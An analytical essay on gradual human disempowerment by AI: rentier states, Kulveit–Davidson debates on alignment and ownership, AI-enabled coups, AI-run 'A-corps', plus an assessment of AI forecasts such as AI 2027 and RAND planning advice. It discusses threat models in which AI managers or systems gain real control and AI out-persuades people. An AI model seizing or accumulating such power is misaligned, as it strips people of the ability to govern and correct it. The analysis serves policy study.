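Security forces protect citizens partly because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In August 1991, commanders of elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would need far fewer people to cooperate in order to use force. This matters even in democracies, where leaders who lose elections leave office partly because nobody would help them stay.

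The legal system also depends on people to write, interpret and apply the law. Politicians may start asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. People would still formally be in charge, but they might approve what the AI proposes with little review, like an official who signs 800 refusals a day. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that governments may come to treat human decisions as "an inefficiency or security risk". If AI systems write laws that are too long and change too often for anyone to follow, citizens will also need an AI system to tell them their rights.

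These three kinds of dependence could disappear at different times. A government might get most of its revenue from AI while its army still consists of people with parents and children among the taxpayers. The argument is therefore much weaker for a state that has automated only its offices than for one that has also automated its army.

### When a school stops paying for itself

Suppose a ruler who cares only about tax revenue spends $1 on schooling. The pupils later produce $5 more than they would have without it, and a 30% tax on the extra output brings in $1.50. The ruler gains $0.50, so he funds schools for the revenue alone.

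AI then cuts the value of the pupils' labour to a third of what it was. Every 1 the ruler spends on schooling now adds only 1.67 to output and brings in 0.5 in tax, so he loses 0.5.

| Value of labour compared with before | Extra output | Tax returned | Ruler's net gain | Country's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.00 | 1.50 | +0.50 | +4.00 |
| Two-thirds | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +2.33 |
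| One-third | 1.67 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.67 |
| One-fifth | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.00 |

Once labour falls below two-thirds of its old value, the ruler loses money on schools, but the country as a whole still gains from them until labour falls to a fifth of its old value. Between those two points, only law, votes or conviction keep the schools open. Below a fifth, the country loses money on schooling too, so it continues only if people want it for its own sake.

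When labour is worth a third of its old value, the ruler could restore his incentive to fund schools by doubling the tax to 60%, so that spending 1 on them returns 1. But data centres may be a better use of the money. If spending 1 on them raises output by 8, a 30% tax on that output returns 2.4. A ruler with only 1 to spend would choose data centres even if schools still returned 1.5.

AI may also make schooling more valuable for a time. If it doubles what an educated worker can produce, the tax on that output rises from 1.5 to 3. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a study that models ways of sharing income, distinguishes three scenarios: people use AI only as a tool, AI fully automates some essential tasks, or it automates all of them. A ruler might invest more in schools in the first scenario but close them in the third. According to the study, a shortage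 of robots could also temporarily favour manual workers over office workers. The treasury might then no longer gain from long academic schooling, even while labour in general was still worth taxing.

The example leaves out a ruler's reasons other than revenue for keeping schools open. Parents may revolt if he closes them, and he may want people who can read his propaganda. But fear of revolt would protect the schools only while he needed human soldiers to suppress it.

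### Oil states and pensioners

Some governments already get their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an existing example of their argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "resource curse", the hypothesis that resource-rich states tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. Under the related "intelligence curse", every industry could become like oil extraction, because owners could produce wealth by renting AI workers instead of hiring people.

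Norway is the usual counterexample. When it discovered its large offshore oil fields in 1969, it already had free elections, independent courts and a tax system that covered the whole population. Its governments have since put oil revenue into a public fund and try to spend only the expected return. Equatorial Guinea was already autocratic before its oil boom in the 1990s. President Teodoro Obiang, who took power in 1979, still rules, and many people stayed poor while average income soared. In both countries, oil money seems to have strengthened the existing political system.

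Political scientists disagree about how widely this pattern holds. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries which depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. The resource curse is therefore weak evidence for a forecast about AI.

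The Gulf monarchies pose a different problem for the theory of implicit alignment. Their citizens have little political power and pay little tax, yet they get free schooling, healthcare and often a government job. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, but have far fewer rights. If states simply served the people whose labour they needed, these three would treat foreigners better than citizens. Rulers apparently care more about the loyalty of people who could threaten them than about the labour of people they can easily replace.

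Pensioners also keep their influence without working. Since 2011, British governments have usually raised the state pension by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. Pensioners vote in large numbers and often own property. Workers support pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

These comparisons show that people can keep power through law and votes after the state stops needing their labour. But each of these states still needs people. Norway funds most of its budget with ordinary taxes, the Gulf rulers need loyal soldiers, and payroll taxes on workers often fund pensions. In a fully automated country, almost everyone would be in the pensioners' position. They would be an overwhelming majority of voters, but they would have no working allies who could go on strike.

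Norway's history suggests that the order of events matters, because the country had an accountable government before the oil money arrived. *Position* (2026) similarly urges governments to pass a tax on the tokens AI produces before they lose the incentive to do so.

### Whether votes and laws would hold

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people would still have the vote and could use it to regulate AI and redistribute what it earns.

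In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests a way to make redistribution last. The state would tax AI once to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. At a 5% return, a grant of $200,000 would pay $10,000 a year. A government that wanted to stop these payments would have to seize people's property, which is harder than letting a benefit shrink.

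Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights and taxes depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state even more than they do now. Davidson answered that they already rely on it completely. He has a point, since an employer might not pay wages either if no court could force it to. But workers can withhold their labor if the state stops protecting them, which people who live on a grant can't do.

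Kulveit also doubts that formal power guarantees real power. Britain's tax office descends from customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Voters could likewise keep their formal power over government but lose their real influence.

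Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later drove out James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. This is a good objection to the word "gradual", but the history still supports the idea of implicit alignment, because the kings had to give way to people whose money and soldiers they needed.

### Whom an aligned AI would serve

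Researchers call an AI system aligned if it reliably pursues the goals that people intend it to have. Davidson argues that if developers achieve this, everyone could have a truthful assistant that follows politics for them and warns them when they are about to lose something important. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to such systems could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

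Kulveit asks whom the government's own AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state in general, he argues, officials will merely approve what the systems propose, and no person will have real power. If they serve the president, a republic will turn into a personal dictatorship, which he expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't notice this and change the systems' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people.

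Institutions often reward something other than their declared purpose. The invented benefits office exists to support people who need housing, but the minister judges its director by the size of the backlog. If the director's AI system faithfully helps her reduce the backlog, it may quickly refuse doubtful claims, because refusing a claim closes it. The system would then harm claimants even though it was aligned with the director.

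A claimant could ask her own assistant for help, but that assistant comes from a company with its own interests. Davidson, trying to make the best case for a theory he was criticising, imagines companies selling AI that flatters its users. The companies might also stop offering truthful answers on subjects that embarrass them. He doubts they would do this much, because they need AI that is truthful wherever users can check it, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. Their own staff would also want accurate advice.

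Even if personal assistants are honest, a government could keep the most capable models for itself on security grounds, leaving citizens to challenge its decisions with weaker ones. Assistants would protect people best if the law guaranteed access to the records behind a decision and an appeal that someone had to answer.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that gradual disempowerment would not happen if AI were aligned in the stronger sense of doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson says that even with Kulveit's weaker kind of alignment, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

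### Whether human owners would keep control

If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Davidson therefore thinks the economic argument leads to a different conclusion, in which a few people become extremely powerful but humanity as a whole loses nothing. He adds that if AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push wages down to the cost of running the systems, or people could tax those wages at more than 50%.

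In an invented country of 100 people with a total income of 100, wages make up 60 and everyone earns the same wage. The other 40 is income from capital, and the ten richest people receive 80% of it. The remaining 90 people get 54 in wages and 8 from capital, for a total of 62. If AI replaces all labour and ownership doesn't change, their share of income falls from 62% to 20%. Total income would have to grow 3.1-fold for them to be as well off as before. If it grew fivefold, they would have 100 instead of 62, but the ten richest would have 400 instead of 38.

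Most people in this country would be richer but far less powerful. The ten richest people could outspend everyone else on lobbying, media and land, and the economy would no longer depend on the other 90.

Davidson distinguishes this from a second way of concentrating power, in which a small group uses AI to carry out a coup. A coup requires someone who wants to seize power illegally and AI systems that will obey, whereas the slower process only requires owners to let markets and competition take their course. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups more worrying because they would leave power in even fewer hands. The slower process could also lead to a coup, which would be easier for a group that already owns most of the economy and faces citizens with no economic leverage.

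Wider share ownership would help, but people can't buy shares in a company that doesn't sell them to the public. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada at the time could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Kulveit adds that it is hard to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it, because the most valuable companies of the future may not exist yet.

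Ownership may not bring control either. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and sign contracts, and everything it did would be legally traceable to its human owners. They expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money, leaving those that pursue consistent goals, but they also expect those goals to generally match the goals of the AI managers at the top. The human owners could be in much the same position as the king with his tax office, unless they could dismiss the managers and understood the business well enough to know when to do so.

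Some people doubt that losing influence would be so bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution and hardly anyone regrets it. But aristocrats lost their power to other people, and could rely on laws those people wanted for themselves. If AI systems or the institutions that use them gained the power, they might have no use for such laws.

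### How strongly competition selects

The argument holds only if competition is so fierce that anyone who keeps people in charge falls behind. Davidson thinks the United States, China and a few AI companies will make most of the important decisions. He doubts that the few dozen people who lead them would keep competing until they lost everything, especially if truthful AI warned them. If alignment is solved, he guesses, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

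He compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma that the players repeat. Take the invented contest between two states from the discussion of rivalry. Each gets 3 if both wait and 2 if both rush, while a state that rushes alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. In a single round, both do better by rushing. Now suppose they expect to meet again, with probability *d* after each round, and that each will wait until the other rushes and then rush in every later round. Waiting is the better choice if

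*3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d)*

which is true whenever *d* is at least 0.5. If *d* is 0.8, a state can expect 15 in total from waiting and 12 from rushing.

This result depends on the states facing each other again. If rushing once gives a state a permanent lead, its rival can't punish it later, and the cooperation collapses. Each state must also be able to see what the other has done. Davidson writes that one country's AI would have to inspect the other's code and training data to make sure that the other's systems will keep a promise, but the other country might refuse for fear of giving away secrets. So far, the United States and China have reached only a spoken understanding on military AI, with no way to check it.

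Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large state or company is often more like a servant of the organisation, and he rejects the idea that a few dozen people control it. A chief executive who refuses to replace staff may lose her job to someone who will, and a president needs a party, an army and a budget. These constraints apply to ordinary decisions, but leaders can sometimes stop a policy that threatens them personally. Davidson's objection is therefore stronger for a few powerful leaders than for the rest of the population, whom those leaders could leave behind with little harm to themselves.

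### Whether people could win their influence back

Davidson also argues that people can wait to deal with gradual disempowerment. They would have years to study it and respond with the help of better AI, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could stop it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegating decisions to AI, even a great many, from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people lose every realistic means of taking those decisions back. A benefits office that lets AI decide its claims could recover if it had practised caseworkers, the right to cancel the contract and a law that courts still enforced. The number of decisions AI makes is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless someone also checks whether people could still take them back.

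Sahoo expects officials to lose the skill to contest AI decisions and explains why they might not regain it. In his account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention push governments towards visible crises, and money and experts move away from slower problems. Rebuilding the lost expertise would cost more than relying on AI, so no institution has a reason to do it. In his simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a formal right to contest decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

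Sahoo did not estimate the rates of decay from real institutions, so those dates are not forecasts. To keep skilled people in place, he proposes giving institutions that work on prevention their own budgets, which governments could not divert in a crisis and could change only with a supermajority. A later government might ignore these rules, but it would have to do so openly.

Few people may see the need to protect these means of recovery when doing so is easiest. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the early years would probably look very good for the average person, as goods and services became cheaper and better. People might live comfortably for a long time with little real power while the machine economy grew. He expects the danger to come later, when that growth makes a basic resource such as land or energy scarce and people have to compete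 for it with machines that produce far more than they do.

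## What models of AI integration can predict

David Duvenaud expects comfortable years followed by competition for resources. He predicts the order of events and how they end, but gives no dates. Other forecasters name a year, or say only who will lose. These kinds of prediction need different evidence, and forecasters have done much better at some than at others.

| Kind of prediction | Example from the benefits office | Data that could settle it |
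|---|---|---|
| Direction: who gains or loses | Claimants get faster answers but win fewer appeals | Records from before and after, compared with offices that changed nothing |
| Order: what goes first | The office automates approvals before refusals | One measure, taken in many places at the same time |
| Rate: when it happens | Software makes half of all refusals by 2030 | A long series of readings from a measure that stays the same |
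| End state: what remains afterwards | No official can decide a claim without AI | None in advance, only signs such as officials losing practice |

The order in which institutions adopt AI is usually the easiest prediction to test. A survey that misses half of all AI use will give the wrong dates for adoption, but it can still rank sectors correctly if it misses the same share in every sector. Models based on incentives are most useful for predicting order, because they explain why institutions with the same technology behave differently. For example, Michael Horowitz's theory implies that armed forces will integrate chatbots before autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon seems to be doing. That was a fairly easy prediction, and others have failed, such as Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists.

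Nobody can settle yet whether people will control institutions in the long run. Jan Kulveit expects them to lose their influence, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep control. Both views allow for a long period in which officials are formally in charge and use more AI each year, so the events of 2026 fit either one.

### A 2021 forecast of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that his technical predictions were "eerily accurate" but that his social predictions overall were not even in the right direction, which they say he conceded in a podcast.

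His text supports most of that verdict. He expected companies to turn large models into chatbots by 2022. He thought that by 2025 they would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering, which describes today's "thinking" models well. He was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He expected AI to match human experts at it in 2025, but AI was beating people by late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The same post also lists American controls on chip exports as a timing error, because they began in 2022, not 2024. That is a little harsh, since Kokotajlo wrote only that a "chip battle" with export controls was in full swing by 2024.

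He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He expected the internet to split into four territories by 2026, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Each would have its own censorship and AI propaganda, and most people would stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. He also imagined campaigns relying on AI persuasion ahead of the 2024 presidential election and Kamala Harris winning it, but Donald Trump won. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* co-author as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

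However, some of his social and economic predictions were good. He was right that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026. He also expected that AI shares would boom, that companies would spend heavily on chip factories, and that world economic growth would not accelerate by 2026. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that productivity gains on individual tasks have not appeared in aggregate statistics. He was wrong, though, that chatbots would already have most of their likely users in 2024.

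Kokotajlo therefore conceded slightly too much. His predictions were good when the outcome depended on what a product could do and whether people wanted it, but poor when it depended on how parties, governments and media companies would respond. Those responses are the most important thing for a model of integration to predict.

His success is also weak evidence about forecasts of this type in general. He wrote the story for a workshop, and people still read it because it turned out well. Its success also doesn't show that his ending is right. After ChatGPT's release, he explained that AI takes over the world in his unfinished chapter on 2027, and someone impressed by the first five years could still reject that ending.

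### How *AI 2027* is doing

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have graded their own forecasts for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace and most of the descriptive predictions on schedule. The results look different once the technical predictions are separated from the others:

| Prediction for 2025 | Type | Result |
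|---|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | Technical | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| AI that is great at helping with AI research | Technical | Much help with coding, less with other work |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | Economic | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion by June | Economic | Reached by October |
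| A lead of three to nine months over rivals | Industry | Up to two months among the top US companies |
| AI personal assistants struggle to win wide use | Adoption | Correct |
| Many companies fit unreliable agents into their work | Adoption | Broadly correct |

The table has no political row because the scenario includes almost no predictions about politics for 2025. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The 65% therefore mainly reflects predictions about technology and business, and it gives no reason to trust the scenario's account of how governments behave. The adoption predictions came true, but it was likely that at least one company would find a use for agents.

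The speedup that AI gives to AI research is important, but predictions of it are very hard to grade because few people have measured it. Sarma and colleagues report a controlled trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Anthropic later asked its technical staff, whose median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. Newer tools may well explain part of the difference, but the trial is a reason to distrust self-reports.

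The headline figure also depends on how the authors average their results. They convert it into dates by stretching the scenario:

1. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months later.
2. At 65% of the pace, this takes 33/0.65, or about 51 months, which gives the middle of 2029.
3. The authors got 65% by averaging over categories. The median of the individual predictions is 84%, at which the same journey takes about 39 months and ends in mid-2028.

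The choice of average thus moves the predicted date of superintelligence by a year, even assuming a constant pace. The paper favors averaging over categories because otherwise the seven predictions about computing power would dominate. That is reasonable, but few readers who see a date in 2029 would guess that it depends on how the predictions were averaged.

The economic predictions have held up well since then. One was that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion. This is evidence against the view that firms will be slow to pay for AI, but weaker evidence against the view that they will be slow to benefit from it.

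To grade political predictions, people have to judge how closely an event resembles the scenario. In *AI 2027*, "AI safety sympathizers" lose their positions in May 2027. FutureSearch, which worked on the scenario's timelines, compares this with the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 and sees the same political logic in both, with a commitment to safety coming to be seen as disloyalty. The events are similar, but the scenario involves individuals inside an AI company, whereas the government excluded a whole company after a dispute over contract terms. If a match this loose counts as a successful prediction, many other disputes about AI safety would have counted too.

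Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts are also hard to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open, including his forecast of a government-run AI project, and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. This matters for his geopolitical argument because a rival state can use any model that a developer publishes.

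### Forecasting elections and changing minds

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions about the limits of AI that could soon prove wrong. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the human forecasters work in teams and have simple automated tools.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that both are already proving false. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. If the trend continued in a straight line, the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027.

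These figures don't falsify the prediction, because AI that is 20% behind has not outperformed anyone in the group that Narayanan and Kapoor named. Matching that group would not refute them either. AI would have to clearly beat teams of superforecasters on geopolitical questions, not just on an average over many subjects. The gap has been shrinking fast enough for this to happen within a few years, so the two sides should agree now on which tools the human team may use, to avoid arguing about it afterwards.

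The evidence on persuasion is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. Participants gave up nothing by changing their opinions, so the experiment didn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that people be persuaded to act against their self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to meeting it in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). Their AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

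That result refutes the prediction only if giving to charity is against one's self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an older experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus, and they objected that people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to the new result. But if they are read as predicting that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuasion in general, the new result is good reason to reject that prediction. The narrower claim, about persuading people to act against their self-interest, is difficult to test because no ethics committee would let researchers talk people into seriously harming themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also points to suicides after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are alarming, but they don't compare AI with a trained human persuader.

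### Why the dates keep moving

Predictions of how fast change will happen have the longest record, and it is poor. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions. Forecasters also tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they made the prediction.

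In large surveys, AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the question. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to full automation of labour until 2116. A year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

The 69-year gap between the survey's dates for automating all tasks and all occupations probably comes mostly from the wording of the questions. Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the two dates should almost coincide. But people asked about occupations may picture everything a surgeon or a teacher does, and find it harder to imagine a machine in that role. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic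 deployment. If they were right, the survey would contain an estimate of how long institutions take to adopt AI. Elsewhere, though, they cite the same gap as an example of how wording affects answers.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so these dates don't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023.

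The institute's panel also covers adoption and wider effects. In its first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century". That prediction is about the size of AI's effect, and people could argue for years about whether it came true. Questions about adoption are easier to score if they name a measure, such as the share of firms that report using AI in a particular survey, and a date for checking it.

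Even specialists who follow the evidence every week change their forecasts substantially. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported new forecasts for the "automated coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software, so the forecasts concern the company's dependence on AI. In about three months, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The year before, they had been moving their dates later.

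Such dates are unstable because changing either of two guesses can move them by months. The forecasters track the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people need for them. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If ten more doublings were needed, that change alone would bring the date forward by 15 months. He also lowered the required task length from three years to one, mainly because a new model had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so this brings the date forward by another six months. The forecasters' actual model is more complicated, but it is sensitive to the same two guesses.

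All these dates are for AI capabilities or their use inside AI companies. To predict when hospitals or ministries will integrate AI, a forecaster also has to estimate how long adoption will take to follow and the level at which it will stop rising, which cannot be determined from early data.

### Which signals RAND trusts

Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people use to judge how soon advanced AI will arrive:

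| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Capability needs it but may not follow from it |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and the forecasters may share a bias |
| Continued gains from larger models and more data | Medium | New methods could break the pattern |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them |
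| Economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will diffuse |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. For example, computing power has grown roughly fourfold every year since 2010, but that steady growth does not show when a court will let AI decide a case.

The high rating for investment is debatable even on these terms. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that invest most also make the boldest forecasts, and that a company may invest only because it fears falling behind a rival. If so, five companies spending $100 billion each don't represent five independent opinions about AI. Forecasters also read one another's work, so several forecasts can move together without much new evidence.

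The signals with high ratings mostly concern the resources that go into AI, while economic impact, which depends most on institutions, has a low rating. A planner could therefore be fairly confident that much more capable models are coming and still have almost no idea how they will affect employment by 2035.

### Moore's law and forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change what it predicts, an effect called reflexivity. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He later revised the rate to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades.

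Chip density kept doubling partly because everyone expected it to. A company designing a computer for sale in two years assumed that chips would be twice as dense by then. The firms that made chip-making machines knew that their rivals were working to the same schedule, so they spent what was necessary to meet it. In 1994, the American chip industry's association built a shared technology plan around the forecast. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The forecast could not have overcome a physical limit, but companies used it to coordinate thousands of decisions about how hard to push towards one.

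A forecast about AI can change how institutions act, which can make the forecast more or less likely to come true. Suppose a health ministry believes that AI will soon read scans without help, so it trains fewer radiologists. Ten years later, hospitals buy AI because they can't find enough radiologists. The forecast has come true partly because the ministry believed it. But the shortage could also raise radiologists' pay, which would attract more doctors to the field and keep humans reading scans for longer.

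Governments that fear a rival are especially prone to this effect. If each expects the other to put AI into its armed forces by 2028, both may do so by then, even if neither would have hurried otherwise. A warning can also lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Platforms and election officials prepared for AI propaganda, which might be one reason Kokotajlo's prediction failed, though nobody has shown this.

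Forecasts can influence what they predict, which makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. The success of Moore's prediction doesn't prove that he understood what drives progress in chips, and a warning may not come true because people acted on it. This influence also gives AI companies a reason to publish early dates, because customers and governments who believe them will prepare for AI sooner, often by buying it.

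### What short and conditional forecasts can do

Year-ahead forecasts give forecasters a chance to learn from their mistakes, but the record of such forecasts is mixed. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That result is more impressive if the predicted events seemed unlikely at the time.

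Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey about a single year. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%. According to AI Futures Project, they also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a forecaster's January predictions, one of which she already thought clearly too conservative by early March. She later decided that her prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had also failed, then found that the case was less clear than she had assumed. Even a one-year forecast needs a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether a prediction has come true.

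Forecasters can score such predictions with the Brier rule. For each question, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of

*(p − o)²*

over all the questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty, because forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability that they really believe.

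It also works for conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if something else happens first. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because officials who are told only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether their actions would change that chance.

Suppose a ministry runs ten benefits offices and is considering dropping the rule that an official must sign every refusal. It asks two forecasters how likely each office is to let software refuse claims within a year, with and without the rule. Anna, who has a model of the directors' incentives, says 10% with the rule and 70% without it. Ben looks at how often offices have automated in the past and says 30% either way.

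The ministry then drops the rule in four offices. Three of these automate refusals, and none of the other six does. Only the forecasts whose condition came true count:

1. For Anna, the three offices that automated contribute (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09 each. The fourth contributes 0.7², or 0.49, and the remaining six contribute 0.1², or 0.01 each. The total is 0.82, so her score is 0.082.
2. For Ben, the three offices that automated contribute (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49 each, and the other seven contribute 0.3², or 0.09 each. The total is 2.10, so his score is 0.21.

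Ben's forecast implied that three of the ten offices would automate, and three did. Anna still has a much better score because she knew which offices were likely to automate. Her forecast is also more useful to the ministry, which can decide whether to keep the rule but can't choose how many offices would automate in an average year.

Ten offices are too few to prove that Anna's model is better, and a good score over one year doesn't guarantee a good one over twenty. Superforecasters do well on short-term questions, but in a tournament on existential risk they still disagreed substantially with subject experts after months of discussion, according to Sarma and colleagues.

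A conditional forecast can also be accurate for the wrong reason. If the ministry drops the signature rule where directors are already keen to automate, those offices will automate more whether or not the rule had held them back. To test whether the rule mattered, the ministry could choose the four offices at random.

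## How such models are used in planning

A ministry whose contract for claims software expires next spring has to decide how much work to give the new software, even though forecasters disagree about how fast AI will develop. Its plan must still be tolerable if AI develops much faster or slower than officials expect.

Planners combine forecasts, scenarios and triggers. A *forecast* estimates how likely something is or when it will happen, such as a 30% chance that software will make half of all refusals by 2030. A *scenario* describes one possible future in detail, and planners can prepare for it without knowing how likely it is. A *trigger* is an observation that planners agree in advance will make them reconsider a decision. The ministry's trigger might be a blind test in which AI decides 1,000 difficult claims as well as experienced caseworkers do.

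A *robust option* is a measure that works reasonably well in every scenario considered, even if it is not the best measure in any of them. For the benefits office, keeping some caseworkers' skills in practice is probably robust. The office needs those caseworkers if AI improves slowly, or if it improves quickly and the supplier raises its price.

### RAND's advice on uncertain dates

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around a single date. They compare this with defence planning, where the United States needs a thorough plan for a war over Taiwan even if officials think one unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. The scenarios most worth the effort are plausible, would matter a great deal and have received too little preparation. Some should assume that advanced AI will arrive within a few years.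 Forecasts should also be conditional on the government's own choices, as Anna's forecasts about the signature rule were.

Preparing too early can seem safer than preparing too late. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government isn't ready, dangerous systems may be used without safeguards, and everyone will see who failed to prepare. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the government has apparently only paid early for specialists and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

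Sarma and colleagues then list the drawbacks that this argument leaves out. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to a present one. Badly designed rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, or prevent people from using AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged. The argument also sets no clear limit on precautions, since a planner can justify almost any extra one by mentioning a catastrophe.

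They therefore recommend starting with measures that are worth having on any timetable, such as staff who can evaluate AI systems. Other measures depend on a particular timetable. Planners who introduce strict safety rules now are assuming that powerful AI is near, while those who wait to see whether workers need retraining are assuming that it isn't. Planners should state these assumptions openly and decide when to check them.

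Different policies also need different triggers:

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous capability, even before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists |
| Research and infrastructure | Continuously | Stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Help for workers | When job losses or changes in wages appear | Officials can measure these effects and adjust the help |

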